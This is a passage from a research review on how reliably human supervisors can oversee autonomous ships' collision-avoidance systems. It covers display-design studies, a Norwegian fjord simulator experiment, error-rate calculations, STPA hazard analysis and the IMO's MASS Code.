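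**Information on request.** The best evidence on this trigger comes from *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025). In two experiments, students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each mission, with advice from a recommender that was wrong 20% of the time. With basic transparency, students saw how much weight the recommender gave to speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. With high transparency, they also saw how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had considered, so an attentive student could find its mistakes.

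| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which they chose high transparency | 39% | 43% |
| Never chose it | 16% | 24% |
| Always chose it | 5% | 14% |
| Better at telling right advice from wrong when they could choose | No | No |

In the first experiment, the students accepted 91% of correct recommendations when they could choose their level of transparency, 92% when they always had the high level and 88% with the basic level. How often they rejected wrong recommendations did not differ significantly. They also reported a higher workload when they could choose, but the second experiment did not replicate this result.

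The students asked for more information when a mission looked difficult. Missions on which they asked had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for those on which they kept the basic display. They did not ask significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money (40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones). If supervisors at sea behave the same way, they will open the explanation in crowded water but may skip it in a simple crossing with a passenger ferry, where an error could kill many people. The students were novices playing for a small bonus, so experienced officers might respond more strongly to the stakes.

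Tatasciore and colleagues also combined six of their group's experiments on fixed displays. High transparency made people faster, lowered their workload and helped them tell good advice from bad. This last improvement came from accepting more correct advice, as people did not reliably reject more wrong advice. That is less encouraging for ships than the 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, in which people also rejected more wrong advice. It also limits what any adaptive display could achieve by choosing when to show such information, since the information did not reliably help people stop errors.

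**Cues triggered by gaze.** *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, January 2026) tested a display that responded to where people looked. Twenty-five students, most with military training or service, used three drones to protect a simulated convoy. The display added a message, a colour change or a blinking box if a participant failed to notice an important change within three seconds, but added nothing if the participant was already looking at the right place.

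Participants scored higher with the cues overall (p = 0.013), but the improvement appeared only among those who did the session without cues first. Practice could produce this pattern even if the cues helped everyone. If practice and the cues each added ten points, participants who received the cues second would score 20 points higher in that session, while those who had the cues first would score the same in both sessions because the gain from practice would offset the loss of the cues. Alternatively, the cues may have helped only people who already knew the task. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

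The cues did not significantly change decision times. For complex decisions after an interruption, the median was 7 seconds with the cues and 11 without, but the times varied widely.

It is also unclear whether adaptation was responsible, because Jei and colleagues compared gaze-triggered cues only with no cues. A display that blinked at every important change, wherever the participant was looking, might have done as well without an eye tracker. The tracker failed to calibrate properly for two of the 25 participants, and it covered only the main map. A remote operations centre with 13 screens per workstation would need much wider coverage.

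*Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (December 2025) describes a classifier that used brain activity to label workload as high or low while fourteen people flew five training tasks of increasing difficulty. It rated workload as low on every task for five people and high on every task for two. For two others, it rated workload as high on the four easier tasks and low on the hardest.

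Some of these labels may be right, since a skilled person could find every task easy and someone overwhelmed by the hardest might stop trying. But a display driven by this classifier would have stayed the same for half the group from the easiest task to the hardest. For the two people whose label dropped at the end, it might have added information just as the flying became most difficult.

The August 2026 study *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* gave people a computer-controlled wingman that adapted to them. Those whose wingman also used EEG rated their own performance at 5.75 out of 7, compared with 4.0 in the control group (p = 0.048). The groups had only eight and seven people, and self-ratings are weak evidence of better decisions. The wingman changed its behaviour, so the study is closer to adaptive automation than to an adaptive display.

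### When the display chooses wrongly

A short display can be better on average but much worse in a few encounters. Suppose it saves 20 seconds of reading in each of 100 crossing encounters, but in five of them it leaves out something vital that takes the supervisor three minutes to find. Each 20 seconds saved adds about 45 metres of clearance from the 30° turn, while each three-minute search removes about 400 metres. The total saving is still larger than the total loss, so a comparison of average times would favour the short display. This calculation assumes that the supervisor realises something is missing.

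The information on a display can also change what the operator does. Zhang and colleagues describe a bridge-simulator test in which an operator chose a safer manoeuvre with a camera view and radar data than with radar data alone, slowing down before turning sharply. Leaving out the camera view to reduce clutter would have removed the reason for the safer choice.

A display can make less important objects less prominent without hiding them. St John, Smallman and colleagues, in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (2004), studied an air-defence screen with 27 experienced US Navy users. An algorithm rated the threat from each aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. Selective highlighting also helped in a 2022 study by Frame and colleagues, cited by Jei and colleagues. People identified important elements of military scenes better when an aid highlighted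 only the relevant ones than when it highlighted every person and vehicle. For a ship, dimming a distant tanker is much safer than deleting it. But dimming doesn't help the operator notice a boat that the software has not tracked, because that boat has no symbol on the display.

**Changing layouts.** A supervisor who glances at a familiar corner of the screen and finds something else there loses time. An empty space is worse, since it could mean there are no fishing boats nearby or that the display has hidden them. In a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, 11 of 32 participants wanted 360-degree cameras to avoid frequent changes of camera angle. *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent* warns that support "without operator agency" may be disorienting.

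The usual solutions are to keep everything in a fixed position, announce changes and let the supervisor reverse them. A line such as "12 ships hidden" would remove the ambiguity of empty space on the display, with few drawbacks. Changes can also be subtle. In the study by Jei and colleagues, 88% of participants reported not noticing the cues. Subtle cues are good for comfort, but a supervisor who doesn't know that the display is steering their attention has no reason to check the places it leaves out.

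If the software fails to detect a small boat, it will not raise the display's level of detail. Porathe acknowledges that his display will not open when the system has not detected a problem, and that a wrong diagnosis will bring up irrelevant information and waste time. In Jei and colleagues' experiment, the simulator always detected when a drone had been destroyed, so no cues were missing because of a failed detection.

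A fixed display is no better at detecting a boat, but it keeps the radar picture in view, where the supervisor may notice an untracked echo. An adaptive display that stays sparse until the software finds a risk removes that chance. It can also make supervisors less likely to look for themselves, because they learn that the screen fills up when something is wrong.

One reply is to use triggers that don't depend on detecting a particular ship. Zhang and colleagues' framework already accounts for visibility and traffic density, so fog or a nearby fishing ground could bring up the full radar picture even when the software has found nothing. This works in conditions where designers know the sensors are weak. In other conditions, the display could show a full view of each ship on a schedule, giving the supervisor regular chances to find a boat that the software had missed. At half a minute per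 ship every ten minutes, this would take a supervisor with six ships 18 minutes of each hour.

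## How reliable a human supervisor is as a safeguard

A reliable supervisor intervenes when, and only when, it is necessary. This includes stopping a dangerous turn in time after noticing a boat that the software has missed, and leaving the ship alone after finding nothing wrong. Most research on displays, trust and workload measures things that should help supervisors do this, such as awareness or reaction time. Very few experiments have counted how often supervisors make the right decision.

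### Sensitivity and specificity

A supervisor can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Supervisor intervenes in time | Supervisor does not |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is dangerous | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| The plan is sound | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Two measures follow from these counts:

Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

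Sensitivity is the share of dangerous plans that the supervisor stops, and specificity is the share of sound plans that the supervisor leaves alone. Stopping a dangerous plan too late counts as a false negative, because it prevents nothing.

Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone. A supervisor who takes over in every encounter has a sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of 0, and one who never takes over has the reverse. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, takes both kinds of error into account, but it is misleading when dangerous plans are rare. If one plan in 100 is dangerous, a supervisor who never takes over is 99% accurate.

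### Seven officers on a Norwegian fjord

In 2024, two researchers in Norway published a simulator experiment that counted all four outcomes. Seven second-year deck officers each supervised a manoeuvrable 80-metre container ship through the same eight encounters in random order, for a total of 56 trials. The researchers took the encounters from a record of 1,010 ferry crossings of Storfjorden, in north-western Norway, where the fjord is three to four nautical miles wide and ferries leave every half hour.

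Each officer stayed off the bridge until the system reported a possible conflict. A second chart display then showed the original route and the proposed detour, drawn as a dotted red line. The ship would start the manoeuvre one to two minutes after the alert unless the officer took manual control. In some encounters the plan was to hold course, for example because the other ship had to give way.

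The researchers wrote the plans in advance and made some dangerous or second-rate. Three experts independently assessed the manoeuvres to establish when an officer should intervene. The method excludes any encounter on which the experts disagree.

The set-up closely resembles Madsen and colleagues' 2023 experiment, which also had seven participants and eight scenarios. The two papers may describe the same sessions, so they should not count as independent evidence.

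By coincidence, exactly half of the trials called for intervention, and needless interventions were as common as missed ones. Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy were therefore identical. The results for individual officers and encounters show how much performance varied.

| Officer or encounter | What happened | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter 8 | All seven officers intervened, correctly | 100% |
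| Encounter 5 | Five of seven intervened needlessly | 29% |
| Officer 1 | Intervened in seven of eight encounters, including all four dangerous ones | 63% |
| Officer 4 | Intervened only twice, so missed at least two of four dangerous plans | 75% at most |

These results also imply that the officers' overall accuracy was at most 75%. They intervened needlessly five times in encounter 5, and officer 1 did so at least twice more in other encounters. Since the officers missed as many necessary interventions as they made needless ones, they made at least 14 errors in 56 trials.

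The officers did well in simple traffic, where the red line made the system's reasoning obvious, such as when it turned to starboard to pass behind a ship approaching from starboard. They did worse in complex traffic and tended to take over when the plan was hard to interpret.

Encounter 5 was confusing partly because a ferry departed from the COLREGs by giving way to a larger cruise ship when it should have held its course. The system's plan was acceptable, but five officers overrode it, and two of them steered into a close-quarters situation, with another ship dangerously near. In interviews afterwards, the officers did not know this had happened and believed their awareness had been adequate, so a questionnaire would have recorded these interventions as successes.

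The officers' ratings of how well they understood the system had no clear connection with how often they intervened or how accurate they were. With seven participants, the study could have detected only a very strong connection. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of approving a system because its supervisors say they understand it.

Some of the needless interventions are less worrying than they look, because several officers said they took over to carry out the manoeuvre as quickly as possible. The fastest intervention came after 15 seconds. A button that starts the proposed manoeuvre immediately, like the one in Porathe's display, would turn such interventions into approvals and raise specificity without any change in the officers' judgment.

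Other features of the experiment probably made the officers look better than they would on a real watch. The system always alerted them when they needed to pay attention. Half of the encounters required intervention, so they had reason to be suspicious, whereas a supervisor who has seen hundreds of sound plans in a row may stop checking. Each officer also faced only four dangerous plans, and someone who catches half of all dangerous plans would catch all four by luck one time in 16.

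Later experiments, including those by Madsen and colleagues (2025) and Jose and colleagues (2026), have focused on what to show supervisors rather than on how often supervisors intervene correctly.

### When supervision does more harm than good

To illustrate what error rates like these could mean in service, suppose a hypothetical fleet has 10,000 encounters, the system's plan is dangerous in 1% of them, and the supervisors' sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8.

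| | Supervisor intervenes | Supervisor does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plans | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound plans | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |

The supervisors stop 80 dangerous plans and interrupt 1,980 sound ones. Although they judge four plans out of five correctly, only one intervention in 26 is necessary. If each dangerous plan would have caused an accident, supervision prevents 80 accidents. It causes more accidents than it prevents if more than about 4% of the needless interruptions (80 out of 1,980) each cause one.

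In general, supervision prevents more accidents than it causes if:

p × Se × a > (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × h

Here p is the share of plans that are dangerous, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. The average number of accidents prevented by stopping a dangerous plan is a, and the average number caused by interrupting a sound one is h. The example assumes that a is 1. Rearranging the inequality gives the highest value of h at which supervision still does no net harm:

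h = a × p × Se / ((1 − p) × (1 − Sp))

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Dangerous plans stopped | Sound plans interrupted | Break-even value of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80 | 1,980 | 4.0% |
| Sensitivity rises to 0.95 | 95 | 1,980 | 4.8% |
| Specificity rises to 0.95 | 80 | 495 | 16% |
| Only one plan in 1,000 is dangerous | 8 | 1,998 | 0.4% |

A better collision-avoidance system makes supervision harder to justify. When dangerous plans become ten times rarer, the same supervisors prevent a tenth as many accidents but interrupt slightly more sound plans. To remain useful, they would need to interrupt a much smaller share of sound plans.

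A supervisor who intervenes less often interrupts fewer sound plans but also misses more dangerous ones. Signal detection theory, a statistical model of how people tell a signal from noise, describes this trade-off. In its simplest form, if a supervisor with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 intervenes less often to raise specificity to 0.95, sensitivity falls to about 0.52. The supervisor then stops 52 of 100 dangerous plans and interrupts 495 of 9,900 sound ones. Intervening less often is safer only if more than about 2% of needless interruptions cause an accident. Both measures can improve at once only if the supervisor gets better at telling dangerous plans from sound ones, for example through a display that shows which boats the software has detected.

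Nobody has measured h at sea. In encounter 5 on the fjord, two of the five needless interventions led to a close-quarters situation. If one in ten such situations ended in a collision, h would be 4%, the break-even value in the example. But the researchers chose difficult encounters, and most needless interventions in open water would probably at worst delay the ship. An officer who starts the system's own manoeuvre a minute early, for example, adds hardly any risk.

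The calculation has several other assumptions:

- Stopping a dangerous plan always prevents an accident. In practice, the other crew might have avoided the collision anyway, and the supervisor's own manoeuvre might fail. If half of the dangerous plans would really have led to accidents and three-quarters of the rescues work, a falls to 0.375 and the break-even value of h to 1.5%.
- All accidents are equally serious. If needless interventions mostly cause scrapes while dangerous plans sink ships, supervision is worth more than the count suggests.
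- The supervisor is equally good in every encounter. On the fjord, performance was worse in complex traffic, where a planner is also more likely to fail.
- The ship would otherwise sail with nobody watching. A crew that navigates for itself, or a ship that stops when it is uncertain, would be a different comparison.

The example also leaves out everything else a supervisor does, such as talking to other ships or dealing with a fire. It can therefore show whether a supervisor's interventions in collision avoidance do more good than harm, but not whether a ship should have a supervisor.

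### Finding unsafe actions before anyone makes them

Designers can look for supervisors' likely errors in advance. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis that traces accidents to unsafe control actions, meaning commands that create danger in particular circumstances, including necessary commands that nobody gives. Analysts take each command and work through a set of guidewords. In the crossing encounter, where own ship should turn 30° to starboard, the guidewords would produce errors like these:

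- **Not given when required:** the system proposes no turn, and the supervisor doesn't take over.
- **Given when not required:** the supervisor takes over from a sound turn.
- **Too early or too late:** the supervisor takes over with two minutes left.
- **Stopped too soon or continued too long:** the supervisor hands control back before the other ship is clear.
- **Wrong type or amount:** the supervisor turns 10° instead of 30°, which leaves a clearance of 0.4 miles instead of 1.1.

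Zhang and colleagues explain that in remote supervision the main command to analyse is the switch to manual control. The switch is unsafe if the supervisor makes it unnecessarily, fails to make it when it is needed, or makes it at the wrong time. These errors correspond closely to false positives and false negatives. Sensitivity and specificity don't measure how well the supervisor steers after taking over.

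The errors depend on what the system has detected and proposed. Zhang and colleagues distinguish five scenarios, which the next table applies to the crossing encounter.

| Scenario | Who acts | Possible unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects the danger, and the supervisor approves its plan | System | The supervisor approves a turn towards an undetected boat |
| The system detects the danger, but the supervisor rejects its plan | Supervisor | The supervisor replaces a sound turn with a worse one |
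| The system detects the danger but has no plan | Supervisor | The supervisor turns too late or too little |
| Only the supervisor detects the danger | Supervisor | The supervisor spends too long deciding whether to believe the display |
| Nobody detects the danger | Nobody | The supervisor does nothing because the information is wrong, late or unreadable |

Analysts can look for the cause of each error by combining STPA with a model of how operators think. The model separates four activities: taking in information, diagnosing the situation and deciding what to do, carrying out the action, and working with the rest of the crew. Approving a bad plan is mainly a failure of diagnosis, so showing operators more clearly what the software has missed could help. Turning the rudder the wrong way is a failure of execution, so better controls or practice would be more useful.

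The table also shows how much the experiments leave out. In the fjord experiment, the system always detected a conflict and had a plan. The canal-ferry experiment by Veitch and colleagues covered dangers for which the system had no plan and others that participants had to notice themselves. Off Land's End, the cadets took about eight minutes to notice the false position. A supervisor's sensitivity could be high when the system signals that it needs help and close to zero when it doesn't, so a single figure for both cases would be misleading.

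Risk remains after supervisors take control, when they have to choose a manoeuvre as well as judge one. In one STPA study that Zhang and colleagues cite, analysts found about 51% more scenarios at the decision stage of remote control than in remote supervision.

STPA has an advantage for autonomous ships because it doesn't need a long accident record, and they have hardly any. However, it lists possible errors but not how often they occur. Human reliability methods can assign error probabilities to each step of a task, but they need realistic error rates for remote supervisors, which 56 simulator trials can't supply.

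### Shore operators and blame

The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* examined whether operators ashore could catch an autonomous ship's mistakes when it leaves its planned route to avoid a hazard. Such a deviation is dangerous if the ship acts on wrong information or has a fault. Operators might recognise the danger because they have a wider view of the area than the ship does.

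The researchers defined the conditions under which a centre could monitor ships near the coast, then tested that definition in simulations and in real conditions. They also ran shadow trials with maritime practitioners, and these raised three concerns that need more attention:

- People could unfairly blame shore operators when the automation fails, even though those operators had no meaningful influence over events.
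- Operators need ways to help the software with their own insights without having to take full control.
- Centres need dependable ways to use information from untrusted sources, such as members of the public.

Design work since the project's related 2022 publication has started to address the second concern. Porathe's 2023 display, for example, lets a supervisor correct the system's prediction of another ship's course. This also avoids some of the risk of needless takeovers, because the software still handles the rest of the manoeuvre.

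The third concern is the same balance between missed dangers and false alarms. A yachtsman could phone to report an unlit fishing boat that every sensor has missed. But the call could also be mistaken or malicious, and a ship that turned whenever someone called would be easy to disrupt.

A better display would not easily resolve the concern about blame. In the invented example, 20 dangerous plans get past the supervisors. An investigator who examines one may find that the warning signs were on the screen and conclude that a careful person would have seen them. But an employer who relies on a safeguard with a sensitivity of 0.8 should expect one dangerous plan in five to get through, even when everyone does the job properly.

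### What the MASS Code asks of supervisors

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. Under the code, crew and remote operators responsible for the ship should be able to understand the system's outputs, verify its decisions where appropriate, and intervene or override it. They should always be prepared to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task".

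The evidence makes that last expectation look optimistic.

| What the Code asks for | What experiments and surveys have found |
|---|---|
| Operators understand and interpret outputs | Fuller displays improved navigators' awareness in 2024, but comprehension took longer |
| Operators verify decisions where appropriate | On the fjord, officers made the right decision in at most 75% of trials |
| Operators have "ample time" to establish situation awareness | Masters recalled needing about three minutes in an emergency, and some expected to need up to ten |
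| Operators are always prepared to take over | In the canal-ferry experiment, ten collisions happened before the participant had taken control |

The Code gives no figure for "ample time" and no minimum sensitivity or specificity, partly because it sets goals and leaves each flag state (the country where a ship is registered) to judge whether a design meets them. No single number of minutes would suit both a canal ferry and an ocean-going tanker. But without a figure, an approving authority has little basis for rejecting a design that gives the supervisor only 90 seconds.

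Other provisions of the Code deal with workload and attention. Each situation should trigger no more than one alert, where practicable. A screen that shows alerts for several ships should sort them by ship and let the operator pass some of them to a colleague. Designers should plan watchkeeping duties so that people stay attentive. The documents for approval should make it possible to evaluate operators' expected workload. The Code sets no maximum number of ships per person, but adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a new review.

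The master is always responsible for the ship and may work ashore only if nobody is on board. The master should have the means to intervene, but a working override button doesn't guarantee the meaningful influence that practitioners in the BOAUT project were concerned about. A master ashore may be responsible for a turn that began before anyone could have understood it.

The Code's provisions are recommendations for now. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), they took effect on 1 July 2026 and apply to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more. The IMO invites governments to apply them to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ships, including the ferries that much of the evidence about supervisors comes from.

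IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) gives 1 July 2030 as the latest expected date for adopting a mandatory version of the framework, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's report on the May session, several delegations thought 2032 was unrealistic and suggested 2036.

Before then, governments and companies will report what they learn from using the Code, in what the IMO calls an experience-building phase. The committee planned to work on a framework for this phase at its December 2026 session. It also deferred a Saudi Arabian proposal on human-automation interaction to the same phase. The Cook Islands had been concerned that the draft paid too little attention to the human element.

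The experience-building phase could supply the missing error rates. The Code already recommends that ships store, for at least 30 days, enough data to reconstruct automated decisions. After each intervention, researchers could replay the encounter in a simulator to see what would have happened without it. False negatives would be harder to count, since a dangerous plan that nobody stopped may go unnoticed if the other ship gets out of the way. Researchers could find some of them by replaying a random sample of encounters in which nobody intervened.

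### Limiting where the system may operate

A supervisor's job is hardest when an alert comes a minute or two before the ship turns. Designers can reduce the need to intervene at such short notice by keeping the ship out of encounters that its software handles badly.

The MASS Code calls for each ship to have an operational envelope, a description of the conditions in which it can operate safely. The envelope covers the geographical area, traffic, weather, data coverage and division of work between people and software. Each of the ship's systems has an operational design domain, the range of conditions its makers designed it for. A camera's domain might exclude thick fog, while the ship's envelope still allows it if the ship can rely on radar instead.

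Such limits reduce p, the share of plans that are dangerous, and can remove the complex encounters in which supervisors perform worst. They also allow earlier warnings. A forecast of fog may come hours ahead, whereas officers in the fjord experiment had two minutes at most. The Code recommends an alert when a critical system is about to leave its domain.

The limits work best for conditions that the ship can measure, such as wind speed. Software can't count the boats it has failed to detect, so a limit on undetected boats has to use a substitute, such as a map of fishing grounds or a minimum visibility. With a map, the ship will sometimes hand over control unnecessarily in an empty fishing ground and sometimes meet a wooden boat outside the mapped grounds.

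Strict limits also reduce the savings from autonomy. If a ship may not navigate itself in busy straits, its owner needs a qualified navigator ready for each one.

### Falling back to a safe state

Under the Code, a ship that can't stay within its envelope should enter a fallback state that its designers have defined and tested. This might mean slowing down, holding position or anchoring. The ship should notify its operators, and it should be able to enter a fallback state if the data link fails. If the fallback doesn't work, the operators turn to a contingency plan.

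This is better than a last-minute rescue because the ship acts first and the supervisor has longer to understand why. If own ship slows to a stop over half a mile in the crossing encounter with six minutes left, the other ship passes about 0.7 miles ahead. That is slightly less than the 0.8 miles from an immediate 60° turn, but the supervisor doesn't have to choose the turn or even be at the console.

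Stopping can also create the danger it is meant to prevent. In a mirrored encounter, the other ship is 3 miles north and 3 miles west of own ship and heads east at 12 knots. It has own ship on its starboard side, so it must give way, and it turns 45° to starboard to pass behind. If own ship holds its course and speed, the other ship passes 1.6 miles away. If own ship stops at the moment of the turn, the other ship is heading straight for it. The other ship's officer has about 21 minutes to notice and turn again, but the stand-on ship is required to hold its course and speed to prevent this kind of surprise.

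One fallback is therefore not enough, and the Code recommends several independent fallback states where the risk assessment calls for them. But the system may choose between them using the same faulty information about its surroundings that caused the problem. If it has failed to detect a boat, that failure will not trigger a fallback state.

### Leaving the bridge in low-risk waters

The fjord researchers suggest using human supervision where it works adequately, including on a bridge that is periodically unmanned under set conditions. An officer could leave the bridge in open water, return when the system gives a warning, and navigate normally near the coast. Polaris Shipping's evaluation covers a similar arrangement, an unmanned bridge for ocean passages.

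Another invented calculation explains the appeal. It splits the original 10,000 encounters into simple and complex ones and assumes that people handle the simple ones much better.

| | Simple encounters | Complex encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous plans | 20 | 80 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Dangerous plans stopped | 19 | 48 |
| Dangerous plans missed | 1 | 32 |
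| Sound plans interrupted | 449 | 368 |
| Break-even value of h | 4.2% | 13% |

Supervision prevents more accidents in complex traffic, even though the supervisor is less reliable there, because the system makes many more dangerous plans. The argument for limiting autonomy to simple waters is that the supervisor misses only one dangerous plan in 1,000 encounters there, compared with 32 in complex waters. That many misses would be a reason to have a person navigate complex waters rather than rely on a better supervisor.

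The officer's rest periods would have to fit around the traffic. In the crossing encounter, a 15-minute warning leaves the officer enough time to reach the bridge, understand the situation and turn. If two ships are meeting head-on at 15 knots each, the system must detect the danger at 7.5 miles to give that much warning. That is plausible for a tanker that broadcasts its position by AIS, but much less so for a small wooden boat with a weak radar echo.

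Earlier alerts also involve more guesswork about what other ships will do. The fjord researchers chose a window of one to two minutes partly because very early notifications would bring many false or missed alarms. An officer called to the bridge five times a night for ships that then turn away may get little rest and start to expect false alarms. The problem is smaller in open water, where there are fewer ships to predict, but the system still has to recognise a fishing fleet early enough for the officer to get back to the bridge.
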